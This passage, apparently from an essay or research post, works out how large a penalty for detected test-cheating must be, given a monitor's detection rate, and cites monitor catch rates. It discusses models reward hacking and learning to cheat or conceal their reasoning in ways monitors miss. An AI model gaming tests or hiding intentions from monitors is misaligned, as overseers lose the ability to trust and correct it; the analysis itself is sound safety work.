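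The size of penalty needed follows from the same reasoning as for guesses. Suppose undetected cheating earns 1, honest failure earns 0, and a monitor catches cheating with probability d. If the developer scores detected cheating as 0, a model with no honest solution loses nothing by trying. With a penalty of k, cheating is worth (1 − d) − dk, which is negative only if

k > (1 − d)/d.

The language-model monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems and 42–65% on software repairs. A penalty above about 0.16 would be enough at a detection rate of 86%, but it would have to exceed 1.38 at a rate of 42%. Those rates would probably not hold during training, because a penalty also encourages a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Similarly, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' written reasoning, because such training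 could push a model to conceal its intentions.
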